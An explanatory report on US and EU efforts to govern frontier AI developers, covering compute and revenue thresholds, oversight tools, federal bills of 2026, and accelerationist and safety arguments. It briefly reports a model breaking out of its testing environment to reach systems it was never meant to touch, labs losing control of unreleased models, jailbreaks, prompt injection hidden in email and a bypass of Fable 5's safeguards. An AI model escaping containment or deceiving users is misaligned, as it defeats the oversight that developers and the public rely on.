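# Institutional mechanisms for governing frontier AI developers

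## What a frontier AI developer is, and the tools for governing one

Frontier AI developers are the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release. Since 2023, the US federal government, US states and the European Union have been working out how to hold such companies to account. They have to decide what a developer must tell the public, who may check its work, who may stop a model, and who pays if one does serious harm. Some people think new institutions would mostly do damage. Others want public regulators with binding rules, or private inspectors working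 under a government licence.

### Who counts

A law has to identify these companies before anything has gone wrong, and "dangerous" is hard to define legally. So legislators use proxies: how much computation went into a model, and how much its developer earns or spends.

The most common test is how much computing power is used to train a model. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, through a huge number of arithmetic operations, and most American laws and bills set the threshold at 10^26 operations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, traces that threshold to an executive order President Biden signed in 2023. The test is practical because a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before starting it, so duties can apply early. The July text of a U.S. House of Representatives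 bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers a company that has only begun to train such a model, and it counts later fine-tuning along with the original run.

But computation is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. Governor Gavin Newsom of California gave this as a reason for vetoing an earlier bill: "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous." There is also some doubt about which developers exceed the threshold. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The three did not include Anthropic's Mythos, whose skill at finding software flaws had led the White House that spring to consider reviewing models before release. This is a problem for the test, because either outsiders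 cannot estimate well what developers do not publish, or a model below the threshold can cause that much concern.

One fix is to let an official adjust the threshold. The European Union puts its heaviest duties on models above 10^25 operations, but its AI Office may also designate a smaller model that it judges to pose a systemic risk. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the regulator may raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though the same clause requires the regulator to set them to cover developers who present catastrophic risk. If the regulator found a dangerous model below the thresholds, it would have to go back to Congress.

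Revenue tests exist to spare small firms. California and New York use a threshold of $500 million a year only to identify "large" frontier developers, which carry heavier duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a June 2026 federal draft would have required $50 million in revenue before a company counted as a frontier developer at all. Because revenue measures sales, a laboratory with rich investors and nothing yet to sell could train a frontier model and still stay in the lighter tier in those states, or escape the June draft entirely.

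Spending is a closer measure of what a developer can build, though it depends on which costs are counted. A pending Michigan bill would cover developers that spend more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million across their models in a year. CSIS reads the $5 million figure as aimed at DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with a purported cost of $6 million. The full cost, including hundreds of experiments before the final run, seems to have been much higher. A company near the threshold would argue about whether to count those experiments.

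The July FRONTIER Act combines the tests, requiring a developer to meet both a revenue and a spending threshold to count as "large" or "very large." A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Affiliates count, so a company cannot avoid the thresholds by splitting itself up. But a developer with $10 billion of spending and no revenue would owe only the duties of the bottom tier.

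### Why developers might take too little care

Most of the people a frontier model could hurt are not its developer's customers or shareholders. Economists call such harm an externality. The developer does not bear all of the harm, and so has too little reason to avoid it. The potential harms are large. Statutes commonly define *catastrophic risk* as a risk of 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or of at least $1 billion in damage. Smaller cases have already happened. When Rep. Erin Houchin backed the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, she cited a model that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, "reaching systems it was never supposed to touch," according to a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

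Houchin added that such an incident should not stay behind closed doors, which is the second difficulty. The developer runs the tests, decides which results to publish, and can watch a model at work inside the company before anyone outside has seen it. A regulator starts from much less. Even with full access the regulator would struggle, because the technology is "hard to measure", as Andrew Freedman put it in a statement that Capitol Releases carried. (Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes a market of private verifiers, so he has a remedy to sell. The observation holds without it.)

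Some of these harms also cannot be undone. If a thief copies a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and compensation cannot bring back people killed by a weapon that a model helped to build. With most products, society can learn from accidents and tighten the rules afterwards, but the first accident with a frontier model might do severe, permanent harm.

Competition also discourages longer testing. A company that delays a model to test it bears the cost itself, and if its rivals press on, the world may get the dangerous model at about the same time anyway. People inside the companies describe their position in similar terms. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it asked the US government to support an international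 effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. One would expect this request from people who think they cannot slow down alone, though signing it took little commitment because it binds nobody yet. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff argues that independent monitors inside the companies are a promising idea, but that it takes a law to make every company accept them.

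### Seven tools

The table lists the main instruments, roughly from least to most forceful. Liability is listed last because it takes effect last, and its force depends on what courts award and what the defendant can pay.

| Tool | What it is | Who acts | When | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promise | An undertaking that no law enforces | The developer | When it chooses | What it already knows |
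| Disclosure | A duty to publish safety plans and test results, and to report incidents | The developer, with officials, researchers and journalists as readers | Around each release, and after an incident | What the developer found, and whether it left anything out |
| Audit | An outsider's check of the developer against a stated yardstick | An auditor or a licensed private verifier | Yearly, or continuously | Internal records, and sometimes the model itself |
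| Binding standard | A level of safety that a developer must meet by law | A regulator sets it; inspectors check it | Before release or internal use | Which measures make a model safe enough, and which tests show it |
| Licensing | A rule that a model may not go out, or a company may not operate, without prior approval | A regulator | Before each release | The same, for every model, in time for a decision |
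| Emergency order | A temporary government order to suspend or restrict a model | A senior official, in US bills the Secretary of Commerce | When danger looks imminent | Credible evidence about one model, fast |
| Liability | A duty to pay for harm | Injured people and courts | After harm | What happened, and what caused it |

The last column changes most from row to row. Under a disclosure law, nobody in government has to decide whether a company's safety plan is any good. California's SB 53, for example, requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. But somebody has to notice when a company doesn't follow its plan. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

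"Audit" can mean checking whether a company did what its own plan promised, or assessing whether the plan is good enough, which is much harder to determine. The July FRONTIER Act includes both. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, large developers would undergo a yearly compliance audit, and very large ones would also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that government licenses to judge how well a developer handles risk. The IVO would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. It would therefore have to put some kind of number on disasters that have never occurred. Even requiring compliance audits has proved politically difficult. Legislators in California and New York included mandatory outside evaluation in a draft and then removed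 it, while Illinois kept it.

Standards and licences both require the regulator to form its own view of what is safe. Under a standard, the developer may go ahead without approval and is held responsible for any breach, so an overworked agency will miss some breaches. Under a licence, the developer must wait for approval, so an overworked agency will either delay harmless models or approve everything. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on one blueprint for assessment before release, says that such a requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", so the staff and testing tools have to come first. It adds that, with roughly five frontier laboratories to cover, government might do the assessments faster and more independently itself than by building a private industry of assessors from nothing.

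### Acting before harm and acting after it

Lawyers call a rule *ex ante* if it operates before any damage and *ex post* if it operates afterwards, and the two kinds fail in different ways. Most of the tools in the table are *ex ante*, while liability is the clear example of an *ex post* tool.

An ex ante rule depends on a forecast of harm. It applies to every covered model, including those that would never have hurt anybody, and if the regulator has forecast the wrong danger, developers bear the cost and nobody is safer. Under an ex post rule, a court judges a failure that has already happened, so it does not need to guess which possible failures matter. But it acts only after the harm, and a company can owe more than it owns. Ex post rules may still be good enough for harms that money can repair, such as a fraudulent purchase or a few days of lost business, but they plainly are not for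 a released pathogen, which is why arguments for acting early rely so heavily on irreversibility. The distinction between the two kinds of rule is not absolute, because liability also gives developers that expect to pay for accidents a reason to prevent them.

Incident reporting can take place before or after harm occurs, depending on how an incident is defined. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the June 2026 federal draft, unlike the state laws, did not require actual death, injury or property loss before an event counted as a *critical safety incident*. The July bill likewise lists loss of control over a model and theft of its weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. Under this wording, officials learn about near misses that would go unreported if the definition required injury.

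### From voluntary commitments to three federal bills

The main events, in order:

- July 2023: seven companies, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among them, give the White House voluntary commitments, including one to test models before release.
- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, the source of the 10^26 threshold.
- May 2024: leading developers sign a further set of promises, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
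- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a California bill with outside audits, a shutdown requirement and a new state agency.
- July 2025: Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, turns a narrower bill, SB 53, into a transparency law on the advice of experts whom Newsom had convened, as the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announces.
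- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53. In December New York's governor signs the similar RAISE Act, and President Trump orders a task force to challenge state AI laws.
- April 2026: Anthropic restricts the release of Mythos. In June a White House order sets up voluntary government access to models before release.
- October 2026: the White House unveils a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.
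- December 2026: the Force gives frontier developers until the 31st to hire external safety auditors.

For most of this period, the more forceful proposals failed. State legislators responded to the fight over SB 1047 by moving away from liability and towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). CSIS, whose analysis stops in June 2026, found that the bills that became law were modest and mirrored what companies already did. None of the newer state bills it compared in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York kept SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Federal politics has since moved towards stronger measures. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change to Mythos, after which administration officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks began to take them up. By October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee,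 supported a "kill switch" for models that go rogue, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

Three federal bills were on the table in early December 2026, and none is law:

- The FRONTIER Act: Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, which Obernolte has not formally joined.
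- The MONITOR Act: Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced it on 3 December 2026, and it awaits action in the Senate.
- The SAFE AI Act: Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November 2026 and then a discussion draft, which they have yet to introduce.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three bills for the newsletter *Transformer*. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, though the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. The revised FRONTIER Act relies on IVOs and has no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act also relies on IVOs but adds licensing, with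 approval required before any advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, hold models to standards set by the government, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It is also the only one that would let CAISI require companies to keep within limits on how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest of the three. They name delay as its main defect, because most of its measures would take 18 months to begin, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once.

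## The accelerationist case against new oversight bodies

A well-funded group of investors, writers and think-tank scholars believes the United States would be better off without the new regulator that all three federal bills propose. They think faster AI development is good on balance and that new rules on developers mostly do harm. Friends and critics therefore call them accelerationists, though not all of them would choose the label.

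The best-known statement of the accelerationist view is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* describes the manifesto as formalising ideas that had already spread among technology executives and on Twitter as "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. The movement defines itself largely by its opposition to the AI safety field and effective altruists. Its members argue that people will learn how to handle AI only by building it, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*.

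Libertarian scholars reach similar conclusions in more measured language. The most influential are Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and a group at the Cato Institute, who argue mainly from the history of the internet. The accelerationist side also has a political committee, Leading the Future, backed by Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and co-founders of the software company Palantir. John O'Farrell, who left Andreessen Horowitz in 2025 after nearly 15 years, has accused the committee of trying to "intimidate politicians" (Capoot, *Former Andreessen Horowitz partner criticizes VC firm's anti-AI regulation efforts*). The backers stand to gain if rules stay light, which is a good reason to examine their premises closely but doesn't make those premises false.

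### Delay costs lives and wealth

Andreessen's central argument is short:

1. AI can prevent a great many deaths, from disease, car crashes and other causes.
2. Rules on developers slow AI down.
3. During the delay, people die whom the technology would have saved.
4. So rules on developers cost lives.

He concludes that such deaths are "a form of murder." He makes a parallel argument about wealth. Growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology, he argues, but populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so only technology can sustain growth in the long run.

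Andreessen also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value, while the rest goes to everyone else. If that holds for AI, the public loses roughly fifty times as much from a delay as the developer does. This reverses the usual externality argument, because a developer that ignores most of the good it does may build too slowly.

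A delay might also prevent deaths, so the conclusion in step 4 is not enough to reject any particular rule. Suppose a safety review holds up a model for *t* days, the model would have produced benefits worth *B* a day, and the review lowers the chance of a disaster that would do harm *L* by *p*. The review is worth having if *p* × *L* is greater than *t* × *B*. Andreessen thinks *B* is enormous, but the manifesto doesn't estimate *p*. It lists "existential risk" as one of the names that a long campaign against technology has gone by. Even a month's review will seem too long to a reader who thinks *p* is close to zero, but probably not to one who puts it at 1%.

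Andreessen's main historical evidence is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but the country never built them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the idea that a developer should show a technology to be safe before using it, and calls the result perhaps the most catastrophic mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. The example suits his argument because the harm from not building the plants was much harder to notice than the risk of a reactor accident.

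### Officials cannot know which uses will do harm

Thierer's name for the alternative to precaution is "permissionless innovation", which is also the title of his book, the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation*. He thinks the law should presume that entrepreneurs may develop new technologies, and that society should deal with problems as they appear. Innovators, he told the Manhattan Institute, should be "innocent until proven guilty". The argument runs like this:

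1. A general-purpose technology has far more uses than any official can foresee.
2. A rule written in advance will therefore stop good uses along with bad ones.
3. Nobody sees the good uses that a rule prevented, so the mistake tends to last.
4. Harms that do appear can prompt a narrow rule later, when people know more.
5. So the law should allow new technology by default.

Juan Londono, a Cato policy analyst, uses the standard example of the internet in the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026). He writes that thirty years ago, no lawmaker or regulator expected it to produce a huge market in online shopping and countless small businesses. His colleague Huddleston (2026), in *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, compares predicting AI's course in 2026 with predicting the internet's in 1996. She adds that the European Union's data protection law, written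 before current AI products existed, initially kept companies from launching some of them in Europe.

Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's partner, said in a 2024 podcast that regulating AI for what it may become is like outlawing cars because somebody might one day build an uncontrollable one that goes 500 miles an hour. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* transcribes his remarks.

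Andreessen supports the argument with the economist Friedrich Hayek's "knowledge problem". Hayek argued that central planning fails because the facts it needs are scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. But a safety regulator needs to know less than a central planner. It needs to know whether a model can, for instance, help someone make a pathogen, not what every customer wants from the model. So the internet precedent seems to be a stronger argument against rules on how people use AI than against rules on a few dangerous capabilities.

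Thierer thinks experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat", according to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*. Much of his disagreement with safety advocates is about whether an AI-assisted pandemic, or a model that escapes its developer's control, meets that description. The case for waiting to regulate also depends on early accidents being small enough to learn from.

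### The law already covers most of the harms

Accelerationists argue that a new oversight body adds cost and confusion unless somebody can show a gap in existing law. Fraud, hacking and murder are crimes whatever tool the criminal uses, and a company that sells a defective product may have to pay the people it injures. In a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen argued that existing criminal law forbids most of the terrible things people might do with AI, including making a bioweapon. The first of Huddleston's four principles for AI policy is to check whether a current rule already covers the concern.

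This is a preference for one kind of institution over another. Thierer names courts, property rights and contracts among the institutions that governments should strengthen. Like other ex post tools, courts need no forecast of where AI is going. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI and cybersecurity took a similar approach to crime. It directed the attorney general to give priority to AI-enabled cybercrime under existing law, as ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* reports. (ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, is a research group sceptical of heavy regulation.)

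Several people have proposed a version of FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers, for AI developers. In *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* (Frazier, 2026), Kevin Frazier argues that new governance should be reserved for clear market failures or cases where legal uncertainty blocks important development. He ties the market failures to AI adoption and research, which seems narrower than the usual definition because it leaves out externalities. Someone using the usual definition could apply his test and support a regulator.

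### Licences protect incumbents and give officials leverage

Accelerationists object most strongly to licensing, for two reasons. The first is that it keeps new competitors out. Much of the cost of getting a licence is the same for a small company as for a large one, but large companies can spread it over more sales and can afford staff who know the regulator personally. With less competition, the public gets fewer and more expensive products.

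Some go further and suspect that calls for regulation are meant to protect incumbents. Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, described safety advocacy as a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture means that a regulator's decisions come to favour the companies it regulates, and Andreessen lists it as an enemy alongside monopolies and cartels. This worry is slightly at odds with the funding of Leading the Future, since one of its funders, Brockman, co-founded OpenAI, one of the biggest incumbents.

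The other reason, which rests on different premises, is that officials could abuse their power. An official who can block a product worth billions of dollars has leverage over the company that makes it. Officials sometimes use leverage for ends unrelated to safety, such as punishing a critic or influencing what a chatbot tells people about politics. Courts may be slow to intervene if the official cites national security. Even a well-meant approval power is therefore dangerous, because the people who create it cannot choose who will hold it later. Cato Institute scholars see a threat to free expression here, and the institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) asks in its title who will restrain the officials.

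This second argument is strongest against open-ended discretion. A statute that specifies what evidence an official needs, how long an order lasts and which court can review it would reduce the leverage. Some accelerationists accept this. Huddleston prefers an act of Congress to a string of executive orders, though she wants the act to be narrow. Others expect any review process to grow. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews of the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute praised the June order for rejecting formal licensing but worried that government would now decide which models count as "frontier" and which companies count as "trusted partners".

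### Restraint at home helps China

1. The country that leads in AI will have a large military and economic advantage.
2. American rules slow American developers and do nothing to Chinese ones.
3. The American lead is small enough for the difference to matter.
4. So American rules help China.

Andreessen states the first premise in general terms, writing that democracies that fall behind in technology lose to their autocratic rivals. Frazier applied the argument to state laws, warning in testimony to the House Judiciary Committee that such laws could stall AI development while America's adversaries marshal their own laws and resources. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (June 2026) reported two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. That supports the third premise, at least for one important skill. It may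 also weaken the conclusion, because if China has already caught up while the US had no licensing law, something other than regulation is closing the gap.

The first premise can also support more government control. If frontier models are as important as weapons, a government has a reason to keep them away from foreigners, and in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to do so. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, published a month earlier, Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida, had objected to the administration's growing interest in vetting models (Loesel, 2026).

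### Safety from better technology

Many accelerationists would oppose new oversight bodies even if they were convinced that frontier models could do catastrophic damage, because they expect safety to come mainly from better technology. Andreessen holds that more technology can solve any material problem, including those it creates, and cites vaccines for pandemics and the Green Revolution for hunger. For AI, this argument relies on four mechanisms.

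Alignment research is the work of getting models to do what their developers and users intend. Companies have a commercial reason to pay for it, because a model that deceives its users or ignores instructions is a worse product. Researchers also need capable models to study, because some failures don't appear in weaker ones. A pause in development would therefore slow alignment research too.

Defensive tools use the same abilities that make a model dangerous. A model that can find a flaw in a program can help the program's owner fix it before a criminal finds it. Techdirt's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* recounts that Anthropic first gave Mythos to selected organisations for this purpose. Amazon researchers later got around the safeguards on a related model, Fable 5. The security specialist Katie Moussouris read their report and judged that the model's answers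 would help defenders more than attackers. If that is usually so, restricting a model leaves software less secure.

Open models, whose weights anybody can download, let outside researchers look for faults without asking the developer. They also give defensive abilities to hospitals and small companies that could never negotiate special access. And they make it harder for one company or government to control the technology.

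Competition among AIs is the most speculative of the four. If there are many systems of similar strength with different owners, others can detect and resist one that misbehaves. The same reasoning leads people to prefer several rival powers to a single ruler.

The four mechanisms support a case against new institutions only if developers adopt the safer technology without compulsion and new institutions slow its arrival more than they speed its adoption. Someone could accept all four mechanisms and still want a law requiring every company to use the best available safeguards.

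### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, answered Andreessen in a November 2023 essay, *My Techno-Optimism*. He agreed that technology has done immense good and that delay does great harm. But he thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed, and he called his position "d/acc". The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. "Differential" here means that society should speed up some technologies more than others.

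Buterin sorts technologies by whether they make attack or defence easier. When defence is easier, people can protect themselves without a powerful central authority, so both safety and freedom improve. Technologies that favour attack leave people with either constant danger or a strong state that watches everyone. He therefore wants more money and talent to go into defensive technologies such as vaccines, air filtration, secure software, cryptography, and tools that help people judge what is true online.

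Andreessen trusts profit to steer invention, but Buterin thinks the profit motive will leave defences such as clean indoor air underfunded, because they protect many people who never pay for them. He thinks people have to choose the better direction deliberately. He also takes seriously the possibility that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, which Andreessen dismisses. And he doubts that competition among AIs would stay balanced, because in his experience with Ethereum, it takes constant effort to keep any one group from becoming dominant.

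Buterin, who calls himself a techno-optimist, is also willing to use law. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he favoured liability for AI harms and, if that proved too weak, a way to slow the world's industrial-scale AI hardware in an emergency. His "soft pause" would cut available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two to give people time to prepare. In one version, large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies signed off every week. That power is more drastic than those in most of the American bills.

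### The split of 2026

In 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz backed Donald Trump partly because he promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. For more than a year they seemed to get what they wanted. As late as May 2026, Trump postponed a broad order on AI and cybersecurity that he was about to sign, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The narrower order he signed on 2 June asked developers to submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* treated it as evidence that accelerationists still ran AI policy.

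Ten days later the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, then asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. These were far stronger interventions than anything in Biden's order, and Trump's allies reacted in very different ways.

Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, first defended the action against Anthropic. Techdirt, a fierce critic of his, quotes him as writing that the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". By the end of June, after the OpenAI request, he was praising Trump's original pro-innovation strategy and warning, in a post that Axios quoted, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." The two statements are compatible if he thought Anthropic's case was exceptional, but in the first he concedes that government may sometimes stop a model on safety grounds. Andreessen and Horowitz said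 little. Techdirt looked for public signs that they regretted backing Trump and found none.

Thierer was consistent and criticized Republicans too. He told a reporter that there had been a "vibe shift" in the Trump administration and that one of its aims now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic", according to R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). He saw the episode as confirming the argument about leverage. He had also attacked a bill by Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* quotes his complaint that it would bring open-ended liability and "even flirts with the idea of nationalization of AI labs."

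Others began asking for rules. Executives at frontier companies told Politico that the improvised controls did more damage than anything Biden had proposed (Constantin, 2026, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*). Mark Pincus, an investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target."

Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's original AI policy, made the most detailed diagnosis in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). He argued that the voluntary order had become a compulsory licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, not even the government. Without a safety standard, he said, officials had no basis for granting approval and would keep refusing it. The foundation now supports the FRONTIER Act's licensed private verifiers. It expects them to compete on speed, price and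 competence, and to lose their licences for biased or shoddy work.

Cato's position has shifted less. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading developers a positive step in many ways. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) would accept a federal statute if it replaced the varied state laws with one national rule. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written after the November elections, notes that many members of the new Congress want heavy regulation but would have to get it past a presidential veto, and treats this as an opening for a light-touch law.

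By December 2026 accelerationists disagreed about whether to have a federal law and what it should contain, but they still agreed that the government should not require a licence for each new model.

### Which premises evidence could test

| Argument | Premise to test | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay costs lives | Safety reviews hold up useful products for long enough to matter | Release dates, and how fast benefits arrive, with and without reviews |
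| Officials cannot foresee harm | Tests before release are poor at predicting real damage | Test results compared with later incidents |
| Existing law is enough | Courts reach AI harms and change what developers do | Outcomes of lawsuits, and safety spending afterwards |
| Licences protect incumbents | Compliance costs keep new companies out | Numbers of new companies before and after licensing in other industries |
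| Officials will abuse approval powers | Political disputes influence which companies face orders | The evidence behind each order, and how officials treated similar models |
| Restraint helps China | Rules, and not chips or talent, decide how large the American lead is | Changes in the capability gap after new rules |
| Technology will supply safety | Defenders gain more than attackers, and developers adopt safeguards unasked | Speed of repairs compared with attacks, and use of safeguards that no law requires |

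Some of the premises cannot be tested empirically. Thierer's "innocent until proven guilty" is a principle about who must prove what. Evidence also cannot settle how much weight to give a patient who dies this year because a drug was not available against a small chance of a disaster that kills millions. The size of that chance is a factual matter, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate it. With so little evidence, the result depends heavily on who has the burden of proof, and accelerationists put it on the people who want regulation.

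## The safety case for binding public rules

People who want binding public rules think a company should have to show that a model capable of catastrophic harm is safe enough before releasing it, and that a public authority should decide what "enough" means. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) was the first full statement of this case. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim.

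### Why early checks matter

Dangerous abilities can appear without warning. A model's overall performance improves smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes improved abruptly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are, but dangerous abilities could still surprise developers without them, because nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task, and users keep finding new abilities after release. Telling a model to reason step by step, for instance, made it better at solving problems. Tests before release therefore establish only a minimum for what a model can do.

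Deployed models are also hard to contain. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around this. An attacker can hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will read and follow. The same output can be harmless or harmful depending on who asked for it, and the developer often can't see who that is. Rules for particular settings, such as hospitals or police forces, don't apply to a criminal who uses a general-purpose chatbot.

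Finally, models spread quickly. Running a model costs much less than training one, so far more people can misuse a frontier model than can build one. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within a week other people had posted them online. Thieves can also take a model before its developer releases it.

A developer that finds a dangerous ability during training can fix the model or withhold it. If it finds the ability later, it can still withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't fix or withdraw the copies others hold once the weights are public. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want rules to apply during development as well as at release.

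The case for having the government, rather than someone else, do these early checks relies on competition. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that staff there understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", according to Fortune (2026). Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment, while Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the call without making similar promises. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that four paying users of AI chatbots then sued, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. The suit may well fail, but a law requiring the same precautions of every developer would remove that legal risk and prevent any company from gaining by holding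 out.

### Standards, visibility and enforcement

Anderljung and colleagues propose three building blocks for regulation.

The first is a process for writing and updating safety standards. At a minimum, the standards would require developers to assess each model for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine it, match the conditions of release to the risk, and keep monitoring the model after release. A chatbot that can answer school biology questions would need no special restrictions, but a model that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture should stay unreleased, and its developer should consider deleting it.

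The United States has made little progress on binding standards. Developers still write their own safety frameworks, and no federal law specifies how safe a model must be. In September 2026 the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised internal controls, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings in a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump.

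The second block is visibility, meaning that regulators know what developers are building and what their tests show. Anderljung and colleagues suggest mandatory disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers. Visibility has advanced furthest of the blocks, through the state transparency laws and CAISI's testing agreements. Lau and colleagues report that California's Governor Newsom also signed two laws in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors.

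The third is enforcement. The mildest form is voluntary certification. A stronger form is a supervisory authority that can demand information, fine developers and publicise violations. The strongest is requiring a licence to release a model, or even to develop one. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing could place excessive burdens on developers of existing models. They would reserve it for activities that could do large-scale harm and that weaker rules couldn't control. Like the accelerationists, they worried about entrenched incumbents and abuse of power.

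They expected standards and expertise to come before the strongest powers. The US government used one of those powers first when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 without a published safety standard. Supporters of public rules can cite that episode too, because it suggests that a government without a statute may still intervene, but less predictably.

### What the coalition asked of the Senate

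On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders and members of the Senate. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter, whose signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group. Two days earlier, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) had described a draft Senate bill that would let the government block models but would also override state AI laws.

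The signatories' main demand was that government, not AI companies, set mandatory and enforceable safety standards. They argued that companies had repeatedly released products that endangered users, that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that outsiders could not tell whether a company was keeping its commitments. Secrecy alone would justify only a disclosure law. The case for standards also depends on the claim that companies, left to choose, will accept more risk than the public would, which the argument from competition is meant to support.

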